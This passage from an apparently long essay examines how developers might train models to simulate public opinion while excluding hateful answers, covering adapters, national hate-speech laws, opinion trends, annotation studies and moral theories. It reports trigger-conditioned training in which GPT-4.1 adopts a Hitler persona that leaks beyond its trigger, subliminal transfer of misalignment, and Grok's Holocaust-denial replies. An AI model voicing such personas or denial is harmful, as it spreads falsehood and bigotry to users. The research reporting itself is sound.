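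For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected over a million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged only 0.09% of Grok's replies as toxic, and none as an attack on people's identity. The period includes 8 July, so probably either the dataset lacks the deleted posts or the classifier missed them. In the flagged replies, Grok was usually playing a character at a user's request or copying a user's hostile tone, which fits xAI's explanation.

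### Prompts, adapters and separate models

The simplest way to confine prejudice to a simulation is to show an ordinary model a few survey answers in the prompt instead of training it on them, because this leaves the model itself unchanged when the conversation ends. Graham and colleagues found that five examples in a prompt reproduced most of the intended shift on economics but, for the right-leaning data, little of the shift on other subjects. However, even the best prompt left Llama 3 70B much further from the public's answers than training on SubPOP did.

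A developer can instead train one model to voice prejudice only when a particular instruction is present. A related technique adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, then omits it when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced misalignment in three settings.

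A behaviour trained to appear only under a certain instruction can also appear without it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when given the instruction, and most rarely or never did so without it. But some also did so when told to be funny while role-playing, or even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A differently worded instruction confined the behaviour much better, but a developer would have to find that out by testing. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the trigger, but prompts that resembled the training prompts still raised misalignment when the word was absent.

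Adapters give a firmer boundary. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. For one of the model's weight matrices $W$, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 32, the adapter contains about 1.6% as many numbers as $W$. Removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly, so a chatbot running without the adapter can't have inherited anything from it.

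While the adapter is attached, nothing limits its effects to surveys. Domingues and colleagues used adapters for all 104 of their fine-tuned models, including the ones whose discrimination scores rose most. A company that runs its chatbot and its simulator on the same base model could also load the adapter into the chatbot by mistake. The return of Grok's old instructions was a similar error.

A separate model for simulation, with access restricted to researchers, makes that mistake less likely. The simulator needn't be large, because the smallest model trained on SubPOP did nearly as well on OpinionQA as one ten times its size. The public chatbot could still report the simulator's percentages, but the developer should not train the chatbot on text that the simulator writes, even on harmless subjects. Bakman and colleagues cite work on "subliminal learning", in which a model became misaligned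 after training on a misaligned model's output about unrelated topics, so filtering the simulator's text for hateful opinions might not be enough.

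## How the line around hateful opinion differs by country and period

Developers who restrict hateful answers to a separate simulator must still decide which answers count as hateful. The marriage example has so far assumed one country at one date, where most developers would readily exclude answer E. But a chatbot with users in many countries has users with different laws and very different ideas of what is normal, so a set of excluded answers that suits one population may be useless or absurd for another.

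### What the law forbids

American law protects almost all hateful opinion. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, made antisemitic and anti-Black remarks at a Klan meeting and talked of "revengeance", according to MTSU's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction in 1969. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it (National Constitution Center, *Brandenburg v. Ohio*). Brandenburg had said only that revenge "might have to be taken". This conditional wording fell short of a direct call for violence, according to a university reprint of *Brandenburg v. Ohio*.

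Answer E is nowhere near that limit, because wanting a new law against certain marriages isn't advocating lawbreaking. However, the First Amendment restricts the government, not companies, so an American developer is free to remove E.

German law is much stricter. BUG's *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code* quotes an earlier version of section 130(1), which covered inciting hatred against parts of the population, or calling for "violent or arbitrary measures against them", in a way that could disturb the public peace. It also covered attacking people's human dignity by insulting their group. The current version also protects individuals attacked for belonging to a group. A ban on marriages into one minority is arguably an arbitrary measure, so a German court might treat a widely published call for one as an offence. It would probably not punish someone for saying they feel uneasy.

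Section 130(3) of the German Criminal Code covers people who publicly approve of, deny or downplay Nazi crimes in a way that could disturb the peace. According to the legal journal *JUSTICE*, conspiracy stories about Jews can fall under section 130(1) if they at least implicitly incite violence, although the section doesn't mention them. The English translation of the code published by Gesetze im Internet shows that the law also applies in some cases to content from abroad that the public can see in Germany.

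France punishes Holocaust denial without requiring incitement or a threat to the peace. In *n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016), the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld Article 24 bis of the 1881 press law, which sets a penalty of a year in prison and a €45,000 fine for publicly contesting crimes against humanity as the Nuremberg tribunal's statute defined them. The law may change again, since a bill reported to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed to clarify this offence and create another for provoking the destruction or denial of a state.

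Article 4 of the UN convention on racial discrimination, adopted in 1965, requires states to make it an offence to spread "ideas based on racial superiority or hatred" or to incite discrimination or violence. Several countries joined only with reservations. The United States accepts no duty under Article 4 to restrict speech that its constitution protects, and Japan accepts the article's main duties only as far as they are compatible with its guarantees of free expression and assembly.

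Article 20 of the UN covenant on civil and political rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred only when it amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In 2012, experts convened by the UN human rights office wrote the Rabat Plan of Action, which proposes six factors to consider before treating speech as a crime under that article: the context, the speaker's standing, intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and how likely it is to cause harm.

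The Rabat test is poorly suited to chatbots. A popular chatbot reaches a huge number of people, but a developer who trains it to match a survey does not intend to incite anyone, and the Rabat plan states that negligence and recklessness are not enough. A single call for a marriage ban in a private conversation is also unlikely to cause violence. A chatbot could therefore give answer E to 100,000 people without meeting the test, even if nobody would think this acceptable.

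Some countries protect religious beliefs as well as believers. Section 295-C of Pakistan's Penal Code sets a penalty of death or life imprisonment for insulting the Prophet Muhammad, even indirectly or by insinuation. Its text mentions neither incitement nor intent. The Rabat plan recommends that states repeal blasphemy laws.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it cover opinions without incitement? |
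|---|---|---|
| United States, Brandenburg test | Advocacy meant and likely to cause imminent lawbreaking | No |
| Germany, section 130(1) | Inciting hatred, calling for violent or arbitrary measures, degrading a group | Only if they attack human dignity |
| Germany, section 130(3) | Approving, denying or downplaying Nazi crimes | Yes, if they could disturb the peace |
| France, Article 24 bis | Contesting Nazi crimes against humanity | Yes |
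| UN racial discrimination convention, Article 4 | Spreading ideas of racial superiority or hatred, and incitement | Yes, but some states have reservations |
| UN civil and political rights covenant, Article 20 | Advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement | No |
| Pakistan, section 295-C | Insulting the Prophet Muhammad | Yes |

No country has the strictest law on every subject, so a developer can't solve the problem by adopting the strictest country's law. Applying section 295-C of Pakistan's penal code would remove answers about Islam that American and French law permit, but it would not remove Holocaust denial, which French law prohibits.

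Combining every country's prohibitions can rule out every direct answer to a question. In 2022 Russia extended its ban on "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" from material for children to material for anyone. A chatbot that publicly called homosexuality acceptable might break that law, while a developer elsewhere might exclude the opposite answer as hateful. A chatbot that followed both rules could only decline to answer or report what other people think, and Russian authorities might object even to the report.

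### The French investigation into Grok

Prosecutors in Paris are applying a Holocaust denial law to a chatbot. In November 2025, Grok falsely claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus, and that the cyanide traces found there did not fit repeated killings by gas. *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), by the rights groups LDH and SOS Racisme, includes the post and announces their criminal complaint.

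Grok's account later acknowledged that the reply was wrong and cited evidence that the Nazis had murdered more than a million people at Auschwitz, according to the Associated Press. When its reporters asked Grok about Auschwitz that week, the answers appeared accurate. The prosecutors added the denial posts to an investigation of X that they had opened in January 2025 over its algorithm.

On 3 February 2026, French authorities searched X's Paris offices and summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, which neither attended. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, reports that X called the allegations baseless and denied wrongdoing. Musk welcomed a report that American justice officials had refused to help the French investigators, according to CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon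 Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026).

On 7 May, the Paris prosecutor's office announced that the case had moved to investigating judges, with a judicial investigation on nine grounds (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Most concern personal data, sexual images and the running of the platform, but one is the offence of contesting crimes against humanity, which the office says Grok "facilitated". The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a stage at which they are suspects but not yet on trial. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that Musk had earlier called the investigation politically motivated.

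In the most recent news, from late August, Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, had written a book calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. The book was due out on 2 September. No court has yet decided whether anyone is criminally responsible for what Grok wrote.

The charge is worded so that Grok is the means of the alleged offence and any responsibility lies with the people and companies behind it, which matters for models trained on surveys. If 1% of a population denies the Holocaust and a developer trains a public chatbot to match that population exactly, the developer has chosen in advance how often the chatbot will deny it. That looks worse than an accidental failure, though a court might see it differently if the model were a research simulator with restricted access. A chatbot does not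 contest the Holocaust by reporting that 1% of people deny it, particularly if it adds that they are wrong.

### Opinions that used to be normal

Public opinion can move even further than the law. Gallup, an American polling company, has asked about marriage between Black and white people since 1958. The figures below come from *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021).

| Year | Americans who approve |
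|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% |
| 1968 | 20% |
| 1978 | 36% |
| 1991 | 48% |
| 1997 | 64% |
| 2013 | 87% |
| 2021 | 94% |

Gallup changed the names it used for the groups during this period, but a rise of 90 points is far too large for the wording to explain. When the series began, answer E was also the law in 24 states. The Supreme Court struck down the last 16 state bans in 1967.

If a developer removed every answer except approval, they would remove 6% of the answers from the 2021 survey and 96% from the 1958 survey. The KL divergence of the filtered answers from the originals would be 0.06 nats for 2021 and 3.2 nats for 1958. A historian who applied today's exclusions to a simulation of America in 1958 would get a population in which everyone approved, when only 4% of people did at the time.

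The opposite mistake, excluding a harmless answer because it is unpopular, is more troubling. A chatbot built in 1958 to exclude whatever most Americans found unacceptable would have lost the answer "approve", as would one that kept only opinions with at least 5% support. Deciding whether an answer is harmful therefore requires a moral judgement about the answer itself, because popularity is a poor test.

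Opinion can also reverse direction. The share of Americans who told Gallup that gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, but fell to 64% in 2023 and was still 64% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 56% in 2022 to 38% in 2025. A developer who excluded the answer "morally wrong" in 2022, expecting it to fade away, would have been excluding the view of a larger share of the public by 2025.

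Views on immigration have changed even faster. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted less of it rose from 28% in 2020 to 55% in 2024, then fell to 30% in 2025. Wanting less immigration is an ordinary political opinion, and few developers would exclude it. But a target distribution can go out of date within a year. A model trained to match the 2024 figures would have overstated this view by 25 points in 2025.

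A developer should therefore record the dates of both the survey and the excluded set. They may need updating at different times, because a new survey can change the estimate of how many people hold a view without changing how harmful the view is. If the excluded set stays fixed while opinion changes, the developer can track the share of people who hold the excluded views from year to year. If the set changes too, a fall in that share could mean either that people have become less prejudiced or that the developer has become more lenient.

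### One excluded answer in several countries

Differences between countries today are as large as those between 1958 and 2021. In *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (2020), Pew Research Center asked people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality. In Sweden 94% said it should, compared with 72% in the United States, 44% in South Korea, 14% in Russia and 7% in Nigeria. Keeping only the accepting answers would remove 6% of the Swedish responses and 93% of the Nigerian ones.

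Answers to the World Values Survey's question about unwanted neighbours show a similar pattern. The table uses the four national figures from the survey's 2017–2022 round. It assumes that a developer weights the countries equally to build a global target, then drops everyone who would not want a gay neighbour.

| | Would not want gay neighbours | KL cost of removal, in nats | Share of pool before removal | Share of pool after removal |
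|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 0.14 | 25% | 46% |
| Japan | 27% | 0.31 | 25% | 38% |
| South Korea | 80% | 1.61 | 25% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 89% | 2.21 | 25% | 6% |

The filter removes 52% of the pool. Americans and Japanese make up half of the pool before filtering and 84% after, so a target still labelled "global" mostly describes two rich countries.

As in the tariff example, dropping whole respondents also shifts opinions on other subjects. When a developer pools countries, this happens even if the hateful view and the other opinion are unrelated within each country. Suppose they are unrelated, and that religion is very important to 90% of Nigerians, 40% of Americans, 15% of South Koreans and 5% of Japanese (invented figures). Dropping the respondents would lower the share of the pool who consider religion very important from 37.5% to 27%. The model would understate how religious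 the world is because religious countries lost more of their respondents.

The developer could avoid this by rescaling within each country before pooling. Each country would still make up a quarter of the pool, but the Nigerian quarter would come from the 11% of Nigerians who didn't object to gay neighbours. Each of them would count about nine times as much as before, while the remaining Americans would count 1.15 times as much. Only about 130 of 1,200 Nigerian respondents would be left, so the margin of error on a typical question would grow from about 3 points to nearly 9. These people are probably younger, more urban or less religious than other Nigerians, and if so, a larger sample wouldn't make them representative.

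Dropping individual answers instead of whole respondents avoids both problems on other questions, but it would make all four countries appear equally tolerant on the neighbour question.

A cap on the average is as uneven across countries as it is across questions. With a worldwide cap of 2%, the smallest change that meets it leaves the hostile answer at 5.1% for Nigeria, 2.6% for South Korea, 0.2% for Japan and 0.1% for the United States. With a separate 2% cap in each country, the model would show Nigerians and Americans as equally hostile.

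These calculations use one survey question to identify who is prejudiced, but the result depends on the question. In the World Values Survey, 80% of South Koreans would not want a gay neighbour, but in Pew's survey 44% thought society should accept homosexuality. If both samples represent the same public, at least 24% of South Koreans hold both views. A developer who excluded people who gave the hostile answer to one question would therefore exclude some who gave the tolerant answer to the other.

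A principle that seems clear in one country can exclude the majority opinion in another. The most obvious reason to exclude answer E is that it would forbid adults to marry because of the group they belong to. Applied consistently, the same principle might exclude opposition to same-sex marriage. In Pew surveys published in 2023, 92% of Swedes favoured allowing gay and lesbian couples to marry, as did 63% of Americans, but only 2% of Nigerians. The principle would therefore remove the views of a small minority of Swedes, about a third of Americans and almost all Nigerians. Many developers who would readily exclude E would probably hesitate to exclude these views, so they need to either narrow the principle or accept removing very common opinions.

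### When raters in different countries read the same posts

Surveys compare what people in different countries believe, but researchers need to show people the same text to find out whether they also disagree about what counts as hateful.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) compared hate speech labels across five countries in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. Their dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 English posts. Most came from an existing collection that largely reflects North America. The researchers gathered the rest from Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa, using hateful keywords suggested by people there. Raters from these four countries and the United States judged every post, and a majority vote decided each country's label.

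All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. The other 43.8% would therefore be excluded under at least one country's labels and kept under another's. The two countries that disagreed most labeled 26% of the posts differently. Much of the disagreement came from sarcasm, which some raters took literally, and from raters' own views on divisive subjects.

Some of the disagreement between countries is probably chance, since people within a single country also disagree about hate speech. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries find a post hateful. If five raters vote in each country, the two majorities will differ 43% of the time, even though the populations hold identical views. When 90% of people find a post hateful, chance disagreement falls below 2%. CREHate found statistically significant differences between countries, so nationality matters, but the 43.8% figure overstates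 how much. More raters per country would reduce chance disagreement on posts where opinion is divided.

CREHate may also understate the differences across the world, because all its raters read English and three of its five countries are the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. When language models labelled the posts without examples, their labels tended to match those of raters from these mostly white, English-speaking countries more closely than those of raters from Singapore or South Africa. A developer who uses such a model as a worldwide filter will probably apply the three countries' judgements to everyone.

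In a larger study, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), over 4,000 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of about 4,500 English sentences and answered questions about their moral values, such as how much weight they give to care, loyalty, authority and purity. Ratings varied substantially between regions, and the raters' moral values helped explain the variation. This suggests that clearer instructions won't remove all the disagreement. Two people may understand a sentence equally well but rate it differently because one is offended by insults to something sacred and the other objects only to cruelty towards people.

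The targets of prejudice vary as well. For *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 leading models wrote over 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a low income, and left the model to invent the others. The researchers looked for traits that appeared together at least twice as often as they would by chance. For example, ten of the models made high-income characters Jewish disproportionately often.

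A panel rated 784 of these associations and judged 118 harmful. Every model produced some harmful ones, including associations that the same model rated as harmful. Harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, and they tended to involve groups that face prejudice where people speak the language. An excluded set based on English examples could therefore miss much of the prejudice in Hindi or Arabic.

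Le Jeune and colleagues also had the models rate the associations. The models' ratings correlated moderately with the panel's (0.64), but they underestimated the harm of stereotypes about income, work and education and overestimated it for gender. A developer who used a model to compile the excluded set would carry over this bias. Although the stories came from ten languages, all 247 people on the panel lived in the United Kingdom, and people in Cairo or Delhi might have judged a different 118 stereotypes to be harmful.

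## Who may draw the line, and on what principle

A panel of raters can list harmful opinions, but a developer still needs a reason that justifies excluding them. The reason could be that few people hold the opinion, that the law forbids it, that it breaks a moral principle, that voicing it does harm, or that a public process has ruled it out. These standards give different results for the marriage example, in which 15% of people answer D ("uneasy") and 10% answer E ("should be banned").

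### Popular support

The simplest rule excludes any answer below a minimum level of support, one of the options Sorensen and colleagues mention for their window of reasonable answers. The developer chooses only the minimum and takes the other figures from the survey. Anyone can check the result, and nobody at the company has to decide what counts as hateful.

A minimum of 5% keeps both D and E, while a minimum of 12% removes only E. But in a country where 60% of people wanted a ban and 15% felt uneasy, a minimum of 20% would remove the uneasy view and keep the view that favors a ban.

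The rule also removes harmless answers that few people choose. With a 5% minimum, a religion with 2% of the population would disappear from a question about faith, and if 40 hobbies each appealed to 2.5% of people, no hobbies would remain. Pollsters could also accidentally change which answers the rule removes. If they split E into two versions, chosen by 6% and 4% of people, the second would be removed although nobody's opinion had changed.

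### National law

An AI company's policy team is unelected. In a democracy, elected legislators make law in public, courts interpret it, and people who dislike it can campaign to change it. A developer who excludes only what the law forbids can point to a rule that other people made and that users can read.

American law would exclude neither D nor E, and German law would exclude at most E. The problem is harder in a state that itself persecutes the minority. E may already be the law there, and "welcome" may be the dangerous answer, so a developer who follows the law removes the tolerant opinion. A developer who refuses to follow persecuting laws needs some other standard to identify them.

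Criminal law also sets a deliberately high bar, because it determines when the state may punish a speaker. A developer who stops a chatbot from calling for a marriage ban punishes no one, so the law of a reasonably free country works better as a minimum than as a complete list of what to exclude.

### Four moral principles

Philosophers have debated a similar question about the version of utilitarianism that says the best policy is the one that most satisfies people's preferences. If a majority would enjoy seeing a minority humiliated, should that enjoyment count in favour of humiliating them?

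In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argued that "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" should not count. He reasoned that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice. He still counted the malicious person's other preferences.

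This principle depends on motives, which surveys seldom record. Some people may choose E out of hatred and others out of fear for their own community, and some who choose D may be more malicious than some who choose E.

Heath (1988) argues that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its own most fundamental ethical principles, and would have disturbing implications for individual liberty. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, objects to the weight that Harsanyi's approach gives to kindness. If people's preferences include a pure concern for the welfare of others, adding up preferences counts that welfare more than once. Ng concludes that happiness should be counted instead of preferences. On that view, removing malicious preferences and keeping benevolent ones would still leave a distorted total.

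In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of something, from an external preference, "for the assignment of goods and opportunities to others". He thought that counting external preferences was incompatible with treating people as equals, because their chances of getting what they want would then depend partly on how much others respect them.

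This test doesn't require guessing at motives, and it clearly excludes E. But "welcome" is also an external preference if the respondent is thinking of other people's marriages. Applied strictly, the principle would discard answers from the minority's supporters as well as its opponents, and keep mainly those from people who were thinking about their own marriages.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related objection in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979). He argued that counting someone's external preference once is not double counting, and that ignoring it fails to give that person's wishes equal weight. That applies whether the person wants freedom for others or wants to restrict it.

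The political theorist Robert Goodin defended excluding some preferences in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished "input filters", which remove preferences before anyone adds them up, from "output filters", which leave the preferences alone but rule out certain results, as a constitutional right does. A developer has much the same choice between editing the survey percentages before training a model on them and rejecting some of the model's replies afterwards.

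Goodin defends input filters by arguing that we respect preferences because we respect people, so we have no reason to respect a preference that demeans people. He also points out that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone who feels uneasy about intermarriage may wish they didn't, and might be glad if nobody counted the unease. Pollsters could ask people whether they wish they felt differently, but they rarely do.

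In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticised a similar idea among economists who try to correct people's choices for psychological errors. They found no good reason to believe that everyone has a coherent set of true preferences underneath the mistakes. Likewise, a developer can't assume that everyone who answers D or E is really tolerant.

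In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked which beliefs a free society has to accommodate. He required citizens to seek fair terms with holders of every reasonable doctrine, but he thought that some doctrines were "unreasonable and irrational, and even mad", and that with those "the problem is to contain them". Someone who gives answer E would deny other adults a basic liberty because of their group, so E is unreasonable in this sense. Someone who gives answer D is uneasy but demands nothing of others, so D stays.

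This principle separates D from E more cleanly than the other three do. Its hardest case is again opposition to same-sex marriage, which would also deny some adults a liberty.

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objected in *John Rawls and the Political Coercion of Unreasonable People* (2000) that Rawls secures agreement by leaving out the people who would disagree. Rescaling likewise removes everyone who chose E.

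All four principles concern what should count when a society makes decisions, while a survey simulation only describes the society. Harsanyi's argument gives a researcher no reason to pretend that malice doesn't exist, and people who want to contain a doctrine need to know how many others hold it. The principles are a much stronger reason to keep E out of a public chatbot's advice than out of a simulation.

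### Evidence of harm

A developer could instead exclude an answer because of what happens when a model voices it, whatever the motives of the people who hold the opinion. In a classic example from *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers are "starvers of the poor", but that the state may punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house.

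The main advantage of this standard is that it accounts for the setting. Answer E is unlikely to harm a researcher who reads it in a closed simulation, but it may hurt a user from the minority who asks a chatbot about an upcoming wedding.

Nobody seems to have measured how hearing D or E from a chatbot affects people's attitudes. It is also unclear which does more harm in total. A chatbot that matches the survey says D one and a half times as often as E, so D does more harm overall if hearing it once is more than two-thirds as harmful as hearing E once. That is possible, because a mild and polite prejudice may persuade people who would reject an extreme one.

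Some harms may also be too diffuse to measure. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that hate speech erodes minorities' assurance that others accept them as equals. No single sentence does this, so a developer who required proof that a particular answer causes harm might never exclude anything. Accepting any plausible claim of harm, however, would allow the developer to remove almost any political opinion and could suppress accurate reports of how common a prejudice is.

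### Letting the public decide

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. A sample of 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The survey company's tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race.

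According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project "unilaterally moderated" the submissions under criteria set in advance. The project kept hateful statements out of the final vote count, along with duplicates, nonsense, irrelevant remarks and technically impossible requests. About a quarter of the statements, 275, remained. Anthropic does not say how many of the removed statements were hateful.

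The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the levels of agreement in different opinion groups $g$:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score, called group-aware consensus, is meant to stop a majority from overruling everyone else. A computer sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement needed a score of about 0.723, so agreement of 85% in both groups (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225) would just miss. The researchers had no principled reason for that cut-off. They chose it to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the training method would be likely to work.

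The score protects groups that vote differently, which may not be the groups that suffer from prejudice. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of both opinion groups and everyone in it opposes a rule that everyone else supports. The rule scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and passes. If instead one opinion group unanimously backs a rule against racist remarks but only 70% of the other does, the rule scores 0.70 and fails. The people who object to the rule can therefore block it, and the chatbot keeps whatever behaviour its developer already gave it.

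In practice, the participants supported rules against prejudice. One of the 75 principles in the final list is that the model should choose the response that "least encourages hatred or bigotry", and another covers racism, sexism and discrimination. A statement that AI should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion was left out because too few people agreed with it. Two opposing statements, one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty, were left out because the groups disagreed about them.

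Huang and colleagues trained one model on principles chosen by members of the American public and another on Anthropic's principles. The first model showed less social bias than the second in all nine categories of a standard test, but its answers to OpinionQA were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the public's principles on impartiality. The participants apparently wanted an impartial assistant rather than one that reproduced their own views.

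Two years later, OpenAI tried a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each one, and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the replies, so participants never voted on one another's proposals, whether hateful or not.

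A model that ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposals, but OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt, so the process was closer to consultation than to a vote. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt despite public support: more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules.

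The successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), published the criteria that participants in the same study had used to judge replies. Participants could rate each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and write new ones. The researchers removed entries that were unclear, contradictory, irrelevant or didn't follow the instructions, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They did not list hatefulness as a reason for removing an entry.

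In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. One criterion was that the model should comply as long as its advice stayed within the law. Participants rated this criterion negatively on average, so they did not treat legality as enough reason to comply.

The full dataset keeps that criterion along with its ratings, much as a chatbot can report a prejudice without voicing it. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about being gay, one of its criteria requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, which a representative sample of Nigerians would almost certainly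 not have chosen.

Neither company has let the public make the main decisions. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues describe Claude's 2026 constitution as an attempt to give Claude the values Anthropic wants it to follow.

The best argument for a public process is that people who lose a fair vote have more reason to accept the result than people who had no say in a company's decision. The argument is hardest to apply when the public is prejudiced. A vote among Americans in 1958 might well have excluded the answer "welcome". Organisers can prevent this by removing hateful proposals before the vote, but then they have to define "hateful" before the public has voted on a definition.

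### Where the standards disagree

| Standard | D, "uneasy" | E, "should be banned" |
|---|---|---|
| Popular support, 5% minimum | Keep | Keep |
| Popular support, 12% minimum | Keep | Exclude |
| American law | Keep | Keep |
| German law | Keep | Possibly exclude |
| Harsanyi | Exclude if malicious | Exclude if malicious |
| Dworkin | Exclude if about other people's marriages | Exclude |
| Goodin | Exclude if the person disowns it | Exclude as demeaning |
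| Rawls | Keep | Exclude |
| Evidence of harm, public chatbot | Unclear | Probably exclude |
| Evidence of harm, closed simulation | Keep | Keep |
| Principles from the 2023 public process | Probably exclude | Exclude |

The public principles probably exclude D because of how the training works. A model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and one principle favours whichever reply is most accepting of different types of people. "Welcome" beats "uneasy" every time on that test, and it beats "indifferent" too. Rules of this kind push the model towards a single answer rather than towards a population's opinions with the worst ones removed.

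For a public chatbot, Rawls's principle seems the most workable basis for deciding which views to exclude, because a developer can apply it to the wording of an answer without knowing anyone's motives. Evidence of harm is better for deciding where to apply the exclusion. A developer can't use either to decide how to treat a view like opposition to same-sex marriage, which the principle clearly excludes but most people in a country might hold.

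### Unequal power in the original survey

Some critics do not consider the full distribution a neutral starting point. Ratto, Moturu and Silver argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) that structural inequality shapes what people believe, so a model that copies the distribution may reproduce existing biases and exclusions while appearing neutral. They draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that some people have far more power than others to define what counts as legitimate knowledge. Bourdieu's 1973 essay *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* also criticised pollsters for assuming that everyone has an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

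The marriage question shows what Bourdieu meant. Pollsters ask people across the whole country about marrying into the minority, but seldom ask the minority about marrying into the majority. A ban on these marriages would affect members of the minority far more than most other people, but if they are 10% of the population, they supply only 10% of the answers.

Ratto and colleagues suggest weighting people's views by considerations such as expertise and equity as well as by how common the views are. Suppose 90% of the minority welcome such marriages and none want a ban. If a developer gave the minority half the total weight, "welcome" would rise from 30% to 57% and E would fall from 10% to 5.6%. The result might be a fairer basis for deciding marriage law, but it would no longer show what the country thinks, so a developer who published it as public opinion would mislead people.

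Reweighting also leaves E in place. Ratto and colleagues accept that a system still needs explicit limits based on safety and rights, and that it can treat harmful views as risks to address instead of giving them an equal voice. Their criticism doesn't settle which answers to exclude, but it weakens the claim that a developer who removes nothing has made no choice, because someone has already decided whom to ask, what to ask them and how much each answer counts. But a company that edits the results is also using unequal power, since it usually has far more power than the people who answered the survey.
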